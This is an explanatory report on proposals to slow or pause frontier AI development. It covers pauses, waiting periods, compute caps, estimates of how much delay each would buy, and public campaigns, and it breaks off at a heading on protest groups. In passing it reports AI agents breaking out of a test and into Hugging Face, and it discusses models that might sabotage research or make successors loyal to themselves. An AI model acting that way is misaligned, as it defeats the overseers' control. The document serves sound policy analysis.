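# Ways to work on slowing or pausing AI development: advocacy, research, jobs inside AI companies and diplomacy

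## What slowing AI development means and who can bring it about

Supporters of slowing AI development want to give people more time to make the technology safe, write rules for it and decide how far it should go. Researchers and campaigners have publicly proposed a slowdown since at least 2023, and the heads of the largest AI companies began to do so in 2026. Supporters organise public campaigns, draft laws, do research, take jobs inside AI companies, resign publicly from those jobs and conduct diplomacy.

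The proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The best-known developers are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; and Elon Musk's xAI. To train a frontier model, a company runs thousands of chips for weeks or months. The chips process text and practice tasks and adjust the numbers inside the model so that its answers improve. Training requires compute, meaning chips and computing time. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform.

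The company later releases the model by selling access to it or letting people download it. Before release, the company's staff can use the model, including for research on its successor. A rule that covers only release would not limit this internal use, so some of the 2026 proposals also cover training and research.

### Four demands that people confuse

A pause is a halt to some defined part of frontier AI development, for a fixed time or until developers meet stated conditions. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a pause of at least six months on training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

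A slowdown, or pacing, makes frontier AI improve more slowly without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would instead take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that he believed safe AI was possible. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports another argument, common in the industry, that if a technology can exist, somebody will eventually build it, so an indefinite pause cannot hold. That argument has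 less force against a pause with an end date, which does not require everyone to abstain for ever.

A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, would limit how capable AI can become but not how fast it advances up to that limit. The best-known call for a ban is the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a milder proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but they also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

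The mildest demand is to build the ability to slow down later, without requiring anyone to slow down today. People can support this even if they hope never to use that ability. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberate pacing. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time".

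Confusing these leads to mistakes about who has agreed to what. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic called in June 2026 for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism. Amodei's rejection of a pause in November need not be a reversal, because such a mechanism belongs with the ability to slow later, and a company can support building it while opposing its use now. Headlines add to the confusion. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), a column on the November statements, ran under the words "AI leaders beg: Stop us, please!" two days after Amodei had argued against stopping.

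### Why it is hard to slow down alone

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* said that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios and Martin compare the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. The table ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking first in each cell.

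| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 3 by slowing down too and 4 by racing, because racing wins it the lead and the customers. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing down and 2 by racing. Whatever B does, A does better by racing, and B reasons the same way. So both race and get 2, although both could have had 3 by slowing down together.

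Suppose A's leaders come to believe that racing alone could end in a disaster that hits them too, and they lower their score for that outcome from 4 to 2. A now prefers to slow down if B does, and races only if it expects B to race. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Martin writes that neither company wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage, which fits an assurance game better than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, that assurance would make no difference, because A would race even if it knew B would slow down.

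What could get the companies to stop racing depends on which game they are playing. In an assurance game, credible promises may be enough if each side can check that the other keeps them. In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs. If the numbers are treated as amounts rather than rankings, a government penalty greater than 1 on racing makes slowing down the better choice in both columns. Amodei now leans toward this approach; VandeHei and Allen quote his view that only law can ensure that every company complies. Real companies also make this choice repeatedly, so one of them could slow down for as long as its rivals do and speed up if they cheat. To do this it must be able to see what they are doing, and each additional competitor makes that harder.

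Roughly 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios. Martin notes that AI stocks fell in the week after company leaders called in September for a slowdown, while Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. The same logic applies between countries, with higher stakes. American companies and policymakers fear that slowing alone would hand the lead to China, whose freely downloadable models are closing the gap. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the employees' statement, accepts that no competitor will stop alone and concludes that they have to coordinate to survive.

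Companies sometimes slow down on their own for a while. Altman said that OpenAI paused its model training after its AI agents broke out of a test in July 2026, and Amodei said in November that Anthropic had delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks. A company can evidently resist the pressure described in the table for weeks, but resisting it for a year would be harder.

### Why speed became urgent in 2026

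Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then do the same. Engineers use the current model to write code, run experiments and analyse results. The resulting model does this work faster or more cleverly, so the next improvement arrives sooner. The loop speeds up progress as long as these gains outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code. Amodei says a drastic acceleration across the industry began around that summer.

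He also uses the change to explain why he did not support slowing down earlier. He argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. In his view, today's models are worth studying, so extra time would be more useful now. This is a fair point about research on the models themselves, but a weaker argument against having started on laws, treaties and inspection methods in 2023, since those take years to develop whatever the models can do.

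The most detailed outside measurement of the acceleration is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. For eleven weeks between August and October 2026, a small METR team studied Anthropic's internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

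The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score per model. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. They rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

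Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old rate without that help.

Other ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so messier work may have sped up less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone would also fit a single jump in 2026 followed by a return to the old rate. The acceleration becomes clear only after adding models that Anthropic has not released. Outsiders cannot check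 all of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Doubling is a reasonable central estimate for one company, but the speed-up could be much smaller. It could also be larger, since METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

If the doubling is real, a law that takes two years to pass now has to catch up with what would once have been four years of progress. A month of delay also holds back about twice as much progress as it did in 2024, so both supporters and opponents of delay have more at stake. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a separate METR study of public models, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure, which complicates rules that depend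 on a measured level of capability. Experts with good access can disagree about whether a company has reached a threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

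### Who can slow development directly

Company leaders have the most immediate control because they decide when a training run starts, how much compute goes to research and when a model goes on sale. Governments can bind every company in their territory at once, which changes the payoffs in the table in a way that no single chief executive can. Chip suppliers such as Nvidia control an input that every AI developer needs. They have little commercial reason to sell less of it, so in practice governments limit their sales through export controls.

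Everyone else has to influence one of these three. Campaigners put pressure on governments through voters and on company leaders through their reputations. Lobbyists, legislative staff and candidates for office try to influence governments more directly. Researchers make a limit easier to adopt by showing how inspectors could check compliance or how the limit could safely end. Employees can persuade the leaders they work for or refuse to do certain work. Those who resign and speak out give the press and lawmakers inside knowledge. Diplomats and the experts who advise them try to get two governments to act at the same time, since each has reason to wait for the other.

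The main events so far are these:

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter calling for a pause.
- October 2025: the same institute publishes the Statement on Superintelligence.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic discloses the hacking abilities of its unreleased Claude Mythos model.
- 4 June 2026: Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated pause mechanism.
- July 2026: OpenAI discloses that its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and employees of several companies publish *Pacing the Frontier*.
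- 12 September 2026: Amodei publishes his first essay on pacing, and within nine hours, by the count of Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest AI companies have endorsed a slower pace.
- 29 September 2026: President Trump and company heads, including Nvidia's, sign a voluntary accord at the White House, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report.
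- 5 November 2026: METR publishes its estimate of acceleration at Anthropic.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei, OpenAI's founders and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind issue new statements in favour of limits or human control.

### How to judge whether the work achieves anything

We can measure the results of these efforts at four levels. The first and lowest is attention, such as news coverage, signatures or a shift in the polls. The second is promises from people who could slow development. The third is binding rules, which penalize anyone who breaks them. The fourth and highest is delay, meaning that frontier AI improves later or more slowly than it otherwise would have. Success at one level need not lead to the next, and a company can delay a model without any rule requiring it.

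The results in autumn 2026 differed greatly by level. The September statements drew enormous attention, and the White House accord added promises. But eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. The clearest delay was six weeks at Anthropic, by the company's own account, and a delay at one company holds back the frontier only if its rivals do not advance it instead. When METR published its estimate, AP (2026) reported in its headline that Anthropic was accelerating "amid slowdown calls".

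Even where a result is real, it is hard to say who brought it about. Amodei's September essay appeared about two months after the employees' statement, used its title phrase and linked to it. The employees may have influenced him, but he had signed the statement himself, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, so influence also ran from leaders to staff. Amodei attributes his change of mind to the acceleration and the Hugging Face attack. Martin also cites fears about biological weapons and a series of public warnings, including one from a researcher who had left Anthropic. Critics point to self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its head proposed slowing down. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture,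 meaning rules that only large companies can afford to follow, which would shut out start-ups.

All of these possible causes came before the essay or were present when it appeared, so the order of events can't distinguish between them. Better evidence would be a draft that shows when a decision was made and what changed it, or testimony from people who had nothing to gain by crediting a particular cause. A comparison can also help, for instance with a company whose leaders saw the same incidents but whose staff stayed silent. METR faced a similar problem when it asked why Anthropic had sped up. METR used Anthropic's internal data to rule out one rival explanation, growth in compute, but still called its 80% figure a guess. People who say a campaign deserves credit, or that it deserves none, usually have much less evidence.

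## Deciding what to ask for: the possible measures and how much time each would buy

Anyone who asks for slower AI development has to say which activity should stop, for how long, and what companies may keep doing. Companies improve frontier models in several ways at once. Researchers run small experiments to find better training methods. Engineers apply the best methods in pretraining, the stage in which a new model learns by predicting huge amounts of text. They then train the model further, and staff use the finished model in research on its successor. If a rule blocks only one of these activities, the others continue and can make up much of the lost time.

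### How each measure works

The simplest measure is to delay a training run, as Anthropic did when it moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 or later. A company can do this alone and immediately, because it needs no regulator and no definition of a dangerous model. During the delay, researchers can still run experiments, improve existing models and use them in their work, and they can also use the chips that the run would have occupied.

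A waiting period applies once the new model exists. The best-known version is in Amodei's November essay, which *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes at length. Amodei wants a law requiring a company to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days" before using a significantly more capable model to improve later frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build one successor after another without human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon. He accepts more ordinary uses of AI in research, such as writing code to filter training data.

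During the wait, the company can sell the new model and continue its research with older ones. According to Parekh (2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*), Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself that lets safety and security staff use the new model from the first day. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two further advantages of such a rule. The public would probably get a model before the company's researchers could use it to build its successor, so outsiders would have time to react. The rule would also postpone the moment when a model could sabotage AI research or shape the next model to serve its own aims.

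The rule's effect depends heavily on which models it covers. A California bill introduced in December 2026 would exempt models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says this exemption could undo most of the bill's effect. Training methods improve so quickly that a new model below the threshold may outperform the larger, older models that researchers would otherwise have to use.

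An AI R&D compute cap limits the share of a company's computing power that can go toward making models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would count experiments, the preparation of training data, training itself and any use of AI models that supports these. Safety research would also count if it made models more capable. In their example, a company without a cap uses about 66% of its compute for such work and 19% for serving customers. Under a 20% cap, the share for serving customers rises to 51%, and the share for other research, which includes safety, rises from 4% to 11%. The company chooses how to divide the compute allowed under the cap, so a large training run leaves less for experiments.

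The August proposal by Lifland and colleagues would achieve a similar result by setting minimums. A company might have to give at least 70% of its compute to customers and 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving its models. It would also have to publish nearly all the code and results of its safety research, so a company that disguised capability research as safety work would pay for the computing and share the results with its competitors.

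With capability thresholds, companies work freely until their models reach a set level, and may go further only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. Amodei's outline for a law includes such thresholds alongside the waiting period. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, would tie them to the automation of AI research. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff from the risky research into safety or new applications.

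OpenAI proposed shared thresholds in two steps in November 2026. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower scores are better. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. Standard perplexity cannot fall below 1, so OpenAI must be using a rescaled version. Developers can measure perplexity during pretraining, before they know what the finished model can do. It would miss abilities that a model gains in later training, so Pachocki has good reason to want to combine it with other measurements. Companies would keep to the limits until they understood their models' behaviour and had better tools for monitoring it.

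Eight days later Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they think people might be unable to control an AI far beyond their understanding, even if they had aligned it perfectly with human goals. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. OpenAI wants the first check to measure how well people can monitor a model, but according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it has not specified where the threshold lies or how a company would pass. If the first threshold is far above today's models, it would be some time before the proposal delayed anything.

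A full halt, or pause, can cover either training runs or all research that makes models more capable. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called in November for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he would exempt narrow models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Companies could still sell access to existing models, make them more reliable and help to secure critical infrastructure. Max Hodak, who heads a brain-implant company, objected that enforcement would require a surveillance state. Lifland and colleagues describe a broader halt, in which companies would have to use all their compute to serve customers. That would stop experiments as well as training, so researchers could not test better methods during the pause to use afterwards.

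### Why six weeks can shrink to three days

The most detailed estimates of how much time these measures would buy come from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development and employs Lifland, Larsen and Dean. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the group's computer model of AI progress to estimate how long the measures would delay two milestones. The first is full automation of AI research, when AI matches the best human AI researchers. The second is AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

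A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day period would delay the first by about 2 weeks and the second by about 4 weeks. Each figure is the median of a wide range of results. The figures assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a model, however small. Lifland calls that assumption generous.

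During a waiting period, researchers carry on with the previous model, so research slows rather than stops. Suppose the newest model would make them twice as fast as they are without AI, and the previous one makes them 1.8 times as fast. They then work at 90% of the speed the newest model would allow, and over 60 days they lose the equivalent of 6 days' progress. Later, when AI does nearly all the research, a model 60 days old may be far weaker than the newest one. If the newest would make research ten times as fast and the older one only five times, the same wait loses the equivalent of 30 days. This is why the second milestone slips by more than the first.

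*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies the group's latest model to a more distant milestone, superintelligence. A 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, again because the best AI model already in use is only slightly behind the new one. Since Gould and Bostock used the same forecasting model as Lifland, their result shows that his figures are reproducible but isn't independent evidence that they are right. Häggström did a much simpler calculation for the 14-day wait, assuming that six more generations of Claude would lead to superintelligence. This gave a delay of 84 days, even though he also made the favourable assumption that all progress would stop during each wait.

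The six-week delay to pretraining adds far less time. Lifland's modelling gives a median of only 2 to 3 extra days before dangerous capabilities arrive, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The company continues its research during the six weeks and loses only the extra speed that the new model would have given its researchers. If the new model would have made research 6% faster than the current ones do, the loss over 42 days would be about 2.5 days. The company may recover some of this loss, because researchers keep finding better methods and the run that starts in January can use them. The delay also happens only once, whereas the waiting period applies to each new model. To lose the full six weeks, the company would have to stop its research as well.

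A compute cap slows research directly. Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting capability research to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the phase in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by roughly a year. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any single detail. The cap is far harsher than the waiting periods above. In their example, capability research drops from 66% of compute to 15%, a cut of more than three quarters.

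| Measure | What it stops | What continues | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Pretraining of the next model | Experiments, work on existing models, sales | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Use of a new model to improve later ones | Sales, safety work, research with older models | 2 weeks to automated AI research, 4 weeks to automated white-collar work |
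| 60 to 90 day waiting period | The same, for longer | The same | 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |
| AI R&D compute cap of 15% | Most research and training that improves models | Sales, safety research, work within the cap | About a year |
| Capability thresholds | Training or use above a set level until safeguards are shown | All work below that level | Depends on the level and on how strict the assessors are |
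| Full halt | Large training runs, and research if the rule covers it | Sales, narrow models, security work | As long as it holds, minus any catching up afterwards |

All the numbers in the table come from one group, which openly favours slower development, and they depend on its view of how much AI speeds up research. Someone who expects AI to speed up research only a little should expect a waiting period to achieve less. Lifland and colleagues point out that this person also has less reason to oppose one, because a rule that holds back only AI's contribution to research would slow research only slightly if that contribution is small.

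When a measure takes effect matters as much as how long it delays development. In December, Lifland and colleagues gave median dates in 2027 for AI that matches the best human researchers, the earliest in May. If they are right, a law that took effect in the second half of 2027 could come after the period it was meant to slow.

### Compute caps or safety tests

Campaigners who want a binding rule have to choose between limiting an input, such as compute, and testing whether a company's work is safe. Such a test usually relies on a safety case, a documented argument that a model will not cause serious harm or escape human control. Independent auditors examine the argument, and the company must stop until it has dealt with their objections.

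Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, also published by the AI Futures Project, argues that such a rule slows development too late. Westover compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to stop near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. Testing each model also misses other dangers, such as thieves taking a company's training methods and building a dangerous model that the company itself had held back. Rivals also find it hard to believe a promise to stop later, whereas they can see what a company gives up by slowing down now.

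Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to approve. Dangerous work could then continue with official approval. METR and Anthropic, for example, have already made different judgements about the company's early warning threshold.

Part of the reply to Westover comes from the same organisation. In August, Lifland and colleagues called limits based on assessed risk their best guess at the ideal system. They wrote that a fixed compute cap gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. Time gained later would be worth more, because the danger is greater by then and more capable models can help with safety research. A safety test also makes it possible to act on what assessors find. If a company catches a model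 trying to make its successor loyal to itself, the sensible response is to withdraw that model, which a compute cap does not require. A cap also does not reward a company for choosing a slower but safer design.

The same proposal gives the example of limiting each company to an average existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control) of about 1% a month. Assessors would have to distinguish 1% a month from 3% for a technology with no record of such disasters. With three companies and independent risks, the combined chance of disaster would reach 40% in about seventeen months. The proposal calls this limit enormously high and contrasts it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The limit is still an improvement in the example, because development at full speed there carries a 75% risk.

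For 2027, Westover has the better argument, because auditors can already count computing hours but cannot yet estimate the risk of an AI takeover to within a percentage point. The August proposal is compatible with this, since it recommends starting with simple limits and moving to risk assessment once competent assessors exist. As a stopgap, Westover suggests a six-month waiting period, a ban on using models made after January 2026 in AI research, or a compute cap of either zero or 10% of what companies were using at the end of 2026.

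There is a similar choice between a cap on compute for AI R&D and a waiting period before deployment. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, find that a cap slows research at once, while a waiting period slows it mainly later, when AI does more of the research. They would combine the two. If they had to choose, they would slightly prefer the cap, but they would support whichever was clearly easier to pass. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, prefers blocking the internal use of risky models.

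### Slow down or stop

Amodei and Lifland both want outside evaluators inside companies, mandatory testing and a waiting period, but they disagree about whether a slowdown within the United States can make AI safe enough.

Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. For now, he wants enough time to get through what he calls the "most treacherous stretch" of development, and he has argued that even an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the danger. He thinks a pause would give up the benefits of AI and might let authoritarian states build it first.

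Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He does not think researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping them. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so in his view the two countries need an agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

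Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that under the fallback a country could halt and later resume in a worse position, whereas one that only adjusts its speed can respond to events. Writers disagree about how much ground the United States would lose. Lifland and colleagues estimated in August that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the US advantage in compute, nine to one, is large enough to allow a slowdown.

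Each position has a gap. Gould and Bostock estimate that Amodei's 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year, well short of the year or two he said could make the difference. He could answer that the agency might lengthen the wait and that his capability thresholds would add to it, but he has not shown that his whole package would gain a year or two. As Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also asserts more than he argues that careful work can make the risk very small. Lifland's plan depends on a deal that China may refuse. Without one, his pause might last about a year, much less than the many years he considers necessary. In August, some of his colleagues thought that starting aggressive slowing immediately was clearly good, while others thought it was neutral or only weakly good.

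The choice between the two positions depends on how long one expects the safety research to take. If a year or two is enough, a strong domestic slowdown could provide that time, and a pause would add cost and political difficulty for little gain. If the research takes a decade, only an international agreement can provide enough time, and domestic measures are useful mainly for making such an agreement more likely.

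### Does a pause store up a sudden jump?

One objection to any long pause is that it builds up a compute overhang, unused computing power that companies could turn to AI development all at once when the pause ends. Suppose the supply of compute doubles each year and companies stop training for two years while still buying chips. They would then have four times as much compute as when they stopped. A single training run could produce an advance that might otherwise have been spread over two years, leaving people less time to notice problems along the way. The pause would have added time at today's level of capability but reduced the time at the more dangerous levels above it. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* makes the related argument that pauses do not maximise the time available at the critical levels, and recommends layered limits on research compute instead.

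A cap still has the problem even if the chips stay in use, because a company can switch them from serving customers back to research. If it had limited capability research to 15% of its compute and then returned to 66%, that research would have more than four times as much computing power overnight. Improved training methods can also build up during a halt that covers only large training runs.

Lifland and colleagues agree that the spare chips are a danger and call them "dry tinder". They worry about this most with international agreements, which could last for years or decades and then collapse. For these they have proposed what they call mutually assured compute destruction, so that the surplus chips would not outlast the deal. They consider this less important for a domestic slowdown, which would probably last a year at most. Governments could also raise a cap in steps instead of removing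 it all at once, though this works only if the rule lasts long enough to be phased out.

The overhang is therefore a good reason to plan how a pause will end before it begins. It is a weaker argument against pausing at all, because safety researchers and lawmakers would still have gained the time before the jump. The size of the jump also depends on companies continuing to buy chips that they may not use for training, and some opponents of a pause expect that they would not.

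### What delay would cost

If AI can bring cures and wealth, every month of delay postpones them. Supporters of slower development make this point too. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. IFP also lists faster economic growth and new technologies among the benefits a slowdown could postpone.

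About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly 8 billion. If advanced AI would prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived, a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths, or 0.75% of everyone alive. But if the same delay lowered the risk of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, it would save more lives on average than were lost, even without counting future generations. The assumption strongly favours speed, since no technology would prevent every death at once. Counting lost income would raise the 0.75-point threshold somewhat. Anyone who opposes a one-year delay therefore has to argue that extinction is very unlikely, or that companies and governments would waste the year.

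The case against a pause is stronger if the pause might never end. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer wolajacy, argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. In wolajacy's account, AI advances quickly because investors keep putting in more money, expecting growth to continue. A pause would frighten them, and the money might not return, leaving progress to depend on the slow improvement of chips. But if investment did collapse like this, companies would also buy fewer chips and the compute overhang would be smaller, so the objection that a pause might never end weakens the objection about overhang.

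Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds the fear of a permanent stop hard to understand. Grace compares it to a person on fire who refuses help in case they can never get warm again. Grace argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is so valuable, and that too much regulation would do tiny harm compared with too little. I find it persuasive that governments and companies would want to restart, since they would still want the benefits. But the argument does not fully answer the point about investment, because a technology that people want can still take years to regain its funding.

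The measures also differ in how much of this loss they would cause. A waiting period leaves new models on sale, and a compute cap gives customers more computing power than they have now. Under either measure, people could make fuller use of existing AI while its successors came more slowly. Hendrycks's exemption for models such as AlphaFold would protect some medical research even during a halt.

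Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, proposes almost the reverse of a cap. In this economic model, companies move computing power from serving customers to safety research and leave capability research alone, so new abilities arrive on the original dates. When Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, shifting compute in this way, most of it early, reduces the chance to 51%. Starting from 25%, it reduces the chance to 14%. The best rule tested that also cut capability research did less than one percentage point better. If this is right, much of the expected benefit of a slowdown could come without one, though customers would get poorer service. The result depends on more computing power reliably producing useful safety knowledge. Extra time will help safety researchers more than extra chips if they are short of ideas, or have to see how one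 generation of models behaves before they can secure the next.

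## Organising public pressure: open letters, protests and media campaigns

These measures slow AI development only once a company or government adopts them, and both have strong reasons to wait. Campaigners try to give them reasons to act sooner. Their theory of change, the steps by which they expect their work to produce its result, starts with people who worry about AI. Some of these people must care enough to change their vote, write to a politician or join a march. An organisation then gets them to ask for the same thing at the same time. Politicians begin to fear losing votes, or company heads begin to fear losing staff and customers, so they adopt a measure strong enough to slow development.

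Public pressure is most likely to fail at the step from worry to action. About two-thirds of American adults think AI is developing too fast, but few rank the issue above the cost of living, so a politician who ignores their worry loses little. Pressure can also fail at the last step, because a government may choose the easiest response that quiets the complaints, such as a voluntary accord.

### The public letters

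In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a public and verifiable six-month pause in AI training, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk.

No company paused, and Musk announced xAI in July 2023. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so OpenAI could have complied for a while with little disruption to its plans.

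The letter did get attention, but its effect on opinion is hard to isolate. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. The release of ChatGPT just before that period explains the rise at least as well as the letter does. The share has since stayed between 50% and 52%, as of the latest survey in June 2026.

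The institute's Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 is a single sentence calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. This range of signatories helps show politicians that the demand is not partisan. The statement set no deadline or technical threshold, which made it easy to sign but also meant that no company had to respond. By December 2026 no government had adopted such a ban, although legislators in Washington and London had introduced bills for one.

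A narrower letter may have achieved more. In August 2025 more than 60 British politicians signed a letter from the campaign group PauseAI UK accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. According to *One Year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026), the company had not given the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months after the letter, it did give the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Miller runs PauseAI UK and so has an interest in crediting the letter, and Google may have planned the change anyway. Still, the letter named one company and one promise, so anyone could check whether the company's behaviour changed. The change improved outside testing, but nobody has shown that it delayed a model.

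Open letters also depend on press coverage. *TIME* magazine broke the story of this one, which gave the politicians' complaint a far larger audience. Campaigners have used books and films in a similar way. In September 2025, PauseAI UK held a launch party for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. A month later it screened a documentary in Parliament about a failed Californian AI bill, partly to prepare members for likely lobbying by technology companies.

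### The protest groups and their tactics

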